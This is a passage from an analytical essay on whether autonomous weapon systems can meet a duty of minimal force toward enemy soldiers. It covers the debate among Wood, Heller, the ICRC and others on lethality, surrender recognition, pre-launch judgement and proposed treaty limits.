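States could also change the law. Ohlin and May want soldiers to have a right not to be killed unnecessarily, but they fear that a direct ban on killing enemies whom soldiers could disable might make matters worse. They would pursue the aim indirectly, by setting stricter limits on civilian casualties and banning more weapons, such as cluster munitions. Shue finds the weapons bans more promising, because he doubts that protecting civilians would spare many combatants. A treaty restricting AWS could work the same way, since states could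 agree to it without first deciding whether the patrol had to take its prisoner alive.

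## Whether autonomous weapons can use minimal force

Suppose soldiers owe their enemies minimal force, as Blanchard and Taddeo hold. A soldier can sometimes meet this duty by weighing the options on the spot and acting on the result. With an autonomous weapon, meeting it depends on both the people who launch the weapon and the machine itself.

### What a weapon would have to do

Comparing the options requires knowing what else could achieve the aim, such as using another unit or weapon, or attacking at another time. It also requires assessing whether the people at the target are dangerous, wounded or trying to surrender. The weapon must be capable of more than one level of force. Someone also has to judge, before the launch or during the attack, whether a better chance of success is worth the extra harm.

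A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area, dives onto a target and explodes. Its sensors may identify a soldier accurately, but it has no information about the raiding party or the jammer that could have done the same job. It also carries a single charge, so it can only explode or hold off. It can't wound a soldier instead of killing him, or take him prisoner, so it fails the duty to use minimal force whenever that duty requires something between full force and none.

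A commander can make up for much of this. He could attack the ammunition dump in the desert by launching the munition at dusk, after the guards have left, and programming it to break off if its camera shows anyone nearby. One charge is then enough, because the only choice left is whether to destroy the ammunition or wait. This works for objects, but much less well when the targets are soldiers. If the munition finds the man asleep in the barn, it can only kill him or leave him free to fight, no matter when the commander launched it.

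### Wood's case against lethal machines

The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020), argues that the best reasons for using AWS are also reasons against making them lethal. He accepts their defenders' claims that the machines will process information faster than soldiers, aim better, and never act out of fear or anger. They also don't need to protect themselves. A soldier can usually defend shooting to kill on the grounds that a wounded enemy might shoot back, but a machine can move closer and wait, even at the risk of being destroyed, because its loss matters far less than a death.

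Armies normally win by inflicting casualties, and Wood points out that a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, dead or alive. If a machine can put a soldier out of action by shooting him in the knee, killing him does more harm without gaining any advantage. The same goes for insurgents. A government that regards them as criminals must try to arrest them, and one that prefers to treat them as soldiers must show them the restraint it owes any soldier.

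The radar example shows how much depends on a machine having no need to protect itself. The planners expected the missile strike to kill 3.8 more of the radar crew than the night raid, and to save 0.5 lives among the raiders. If machines replaced the raiders, the strike would save nobody, and the condition 0.5 × *w* > 3.8 would become 0 × *w* > 3.8, which no value of *w* can satisfy. Even an army willing to kill a thousand enemy soldiers to save one of its own could not justify the strike, provided it gave the enemy's lives any weight.

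This assumes that the machines are as likely to succeed as the missile. Suppose again that a working radar would lead to 5 deaths among the army's aircrews, and let *d* be the missile's chance of success minus the machines'. The strike then saves 5*d* more aircrew lives on average than the machines would, and passes if 5*d* × *w* > 3.8. If ten enemy lives weigh as much as one on the army's own side, the strike passes once the machines are about eight percentage points less likely to succeed. At a hundred to one, a gap of less than one point is enough. So an army that discounts enemy lives as steeply as Hurka reports would have to spare the crew only if its machines were almost exactly as likely to succeed as its missiles.

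Wood concedes that if lethal AWS fight more effectively than non-lethal ones, necessity gives no reason to reject them. But he places the burden of proof on states, arguing that because they must review new weapons before using them, they must first show that lethality brings a real advantage.

Wood also makes a legal argument that avoids part of the dispute over what soldiers may do. Even if a soldier may shoot an able-bodied enemy in the chest, as Corn and colleagues hold, in an AWS the rule about where to aim is part of the weapon. Wood therefore thinks that Article 35(2), which concerns the nature of weapons, could forbid a machine built to aim for the heart. He cites criteria the Red Cross published in 1997, under which a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if more than 25 per cent of its victims die in the field or more than 5 per cent die in hospital. A machine that always hit the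 head or heart would probably exceed the 25 per cent limit.

Those criteria, however, were a proposal, not a treaty rule. An army could also change the aiming rule with a software update, which makes it harder to call the weapon lethal by nature. And the St Petersburg Declaration objected to weapons that make death inevitable, but a well-aimed rifle bullet does not always kill.

### When the gentler option is slower, missing or illegal

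A machine that closes in before firing takes longer to act. If it is alone, the delay puts only the machine at risk, but if it is protecting a patrol, the patrol bears the risk, and the zero in the radar calculation becomes a positive number again. Wood thinks a fighter with a shattered knee is unlikely to go on fighting. This is plausible over weeks but less so over the next thirty seconds, when he can still use his rifle or his radio.

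Some weapons cannot be used with less force. Many of the lethal AWS under development resemble today's armed drones, and nobody can fire a Hellfire missile non-lethally. Wood replies that the machine could be required to get a person's permission before any attack likely to kill, and that the person could give blanket permission when time is short. This settles who is responsible for the deaths, but it doesn't make the missile less destructive. Wood's better reply is that a Hellfire costs about $117,000 and a rifle round costs cents, so an army might achieve more with many small drones carrying light guns, which can at least be aimed to wound.

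The law also rules out some means that might spare lives. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, although police may use it. An army therefore cannot legally use gas to clear the radar post, and if no other mild option remains, a lethal attack may pass the test of necessity. These bans don't cover shooting someone in the leg, but that can still kill.

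Such cases suggest programming AWS to use the least force that will work, instead of forbidding them to kill. Wood accepts that this is easier to defend in theory, but he rejects it in practice because finding the least harmful means is very hard in a fast fight and involves moral judgements that he thinks machines cannot make. A rule against aiming to kill needs no such judgement, though he admits that a machine that waits for permission may let civilians or friendly soldiers die.

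### Whether machines would do better than soldiers

Soldiers often fail to use minimal force too. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare AWS with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and angry, and decades of psychological research show that people judge badly under such conditions. Heller expects that AWS will eventually comply with IHL better than people do, and he thinks it would be wrong to reject them if they would cause fewer civilian deaths and "less unnecessary combatant suffering".

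When Heller refers to less suffering, he partly means a quicker death. He contrasts soldiers who burn, or bleed slowly from a badly aimed bullet, with soldiers whom a machine kills instantly. Wood would use the machine's accuracy to keep soldiers alive. Heller denies that the law requires this, because he reads IHL as letting an attacker target a uniformed enemy "anywhere, anytime, with any amount of force".

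Heller is also suspicious of mercy. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view, and they scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man would now reveal where their trenches were. Heller adds that a soldier who is spared may later kill someone. These are good reasons not to let the German go, but they don't show that killing him was necessary if the British could have captured him safely.

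Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who study the ethics of military technology, reply that Heller compares real people with an imaginary machine. His evidence includes one company's report of 94.78 per cent accuracy at sorting pictures of consumer goods, and another's promotional video for a weapon detector meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither shows how a machine would perform among smoke, camouflage and enemies trying to fool it. Schwarz and Renic also cite research on how difficult it is for computers to recognise human actions, especially violent ones.

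Blanchard and Taddeo add that armies value these systems for speed and volume. A person using Project Maven, an American targeting programme that keeps a human in the loop, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour. That leaves 45 seconds for each, hardly enough to look for a less forceful alternative.

Heller, in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts the warning about company claims but not the conclusion. He argues that an army may use an AWS only where the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would, and that the army must prove this. He thinks AWS could meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. Poor training data is a problem for soldiers too, because no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. In a footnote, Heller writes that disabling an enemy is always better than killing him, though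 the law doesn't demand it, and that doing so takes considerable accuracy. He therefore shares Wood's moral preference, and he expects machines to be accurate enough to act on it.

Evidence about what machines can recognise will soon be out of date, whichever side it favours. The larger problem is that Heller judges AWS by how well they comply with IHL. If IHL sets almost no limit on force against able-bodied enemies, an AWS could comply better than any soldier and still kill every sleeping enemy it found. A comparison relevant to minimal force would have to count needless deaths among enemy soldiers, and compare the lethal AWS with both an infantry platoon and the same machine programmed to disable rather than kill.

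### Recognising who is out of the fight

Heller regards surrender as a fairly easy case for machines. Legally, surrender depends on what a soldier does, such as raising his hands or waving a white flag, and not on what he privately intends. Identifying those actions requires recognising objects and movements, and a machine with no fear for itself can watch for longer.

The ICRC is much more doubtful in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). States have never agreed on a single sign of surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. To a machine's sensors, a soldier laying down his rifle may look much like one about to raise it, and a wounded man may wave his arms incoherently in pain. The ICRC warns that using machines that miss such signals, particularly in swarms, could violate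 the ban on denying quarter, that is, on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

Article 41 protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". Umbrello and Wood argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that this depends on the strength of both sides, so better gesture recognition would not solve the problem of identifying who is protected. In their example, tanks crossing a desert meet enemy infantry who have only small arms and no radio. The infantry are healthy and armed and have not surrendered, but they are arguably *hors de combat* because they can do nothing to the tanks. If friendly foot soldiers are walking beside the tanks, the same infantry can kill someone, so the tanks may attack them.

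An autonomous drone raises the same issue when it flies over a company of heavily armed soldiers who cannot harm it on its way to a distant target. Umbrello and Wood think the drone should arguably leave them alone. But if it is escorting a ground team, the company becomes a lawful target. A camera pointed at the company could not show this difference, because it depends on who else is nearby.

This is a very generous reading of Article 41. Soldiers who cannot hurt a drone may still ambush a convoy later, and armies routinely bomb troops who have no defence against aircraft. Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct answer to the case of a supply train far from the front, which everyone agrees an army may attack. But their practical point doesn't depend on this reading. Whether killing is necessary depends on facts about the whole battle, so no single rule will suit every AWS, and commanders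 must be able to change a weapon's targeting rules as the situation changes.

### Judging before the launch

The users of an AWS don't choose the particular target, time or place of a strike. The ICRC therefore concludes that users must assess every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and period of operation, and allow for foreseeable changes. The main aim is to protect civilians and soldiers who are *hors de combat*. A requirement to use minimal force would add to this work, because users would also have to compare each possible strike with its alternatives.

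Heller argues that people who program and activate a weapon away from the battlefield have time to think, while someone supervising it live has to react within seconds. He therefore prefers "meaningful human certification" to live control. Under certification, people approve the class of target and the weapon's reliability beforehand.

Wood (2026) goes further and defends some weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. He compares them to an office thermostat. The person who sets it controls the temperature, even though the device does the adjusting. If he forgets that a sick colleague is coming and the room is too cold for them, he is at fault, but the thermostat was still under his control. In the same way, a commander who limits a weapon's targets and conditions of use can make it an extension of his will.

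The thermostat example also shows the limits of this defence. The owner was in control and still failed in his duty to his colleague. Similarly, a commander may fully control a weapon and use it to kill soldiers he could have spared. The defence is also in some tension with Umbrello and Wood's earlier demand that commanders be able to change targeting rules during operations, because nobody can change the rules of a weapon that can no longer be recalled. Short missions reduce this tension, because the commander can change the rules between launches.

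The longer a mission lasts, the more likely it is that the commander's judgement that the strike would kill nobody is out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance each minute that soldiers will arrive at the empty ammunition dump. The chance that someone has arrived is about 10 per cent five minutes after launch and about 70 per cent after an hour.

### Current use and the rules under discussion

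Most current uses of AWS raise these problems only indirectly. According to the ICRC, armies typically use them against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. A drone that only follows a target its pilot has chosen doesn't count as an AWS on this definition. But the ICRC reports growing interest in swarms, in AI for targeting, and in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Heller noted in 2023 that Russia and Ukraine both had drones capable of attacking without human intervention, although it was unclear whether either had used them that way.

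The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable AWS and any AWS designed or used to target people directly. Other AWS could attack only objects that are military by nature, away from civilians, within limits on time, area and number of strikes, and with human supervision where feasible. The ban on targeting people would protect the man in the barn from AWS, whether or not soldiers must capture him rather than kill him.

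The ICRC's proposed restrictions would not protect the radar crew. A radar is a military object by nature, the post is isolated, and a supervised AWS could destroy it in a single strike within minutes. The attack could satisfy every restriction and still kill four people who would have survived if the attacker had used a jammer. The ICRC argues that attackers may have to choose a different weapon if it would reduce harm to civilians, but none of its proposals extends that rule to soldiers.

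The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president have called on states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. The UN's group of governmental experts, which agreed on its definition of lethal AWS that year, has also replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood attributes the change to some states' view that the older phrase had become too political. Neither the definition nor the new phrase limits how much force a weapon may use against a soldier. The binding limits on force against soldiers still in the fight remain the general ban on unnecessary suffering and the bans on particular weapons, such as expanding bullets and blinding lasers.
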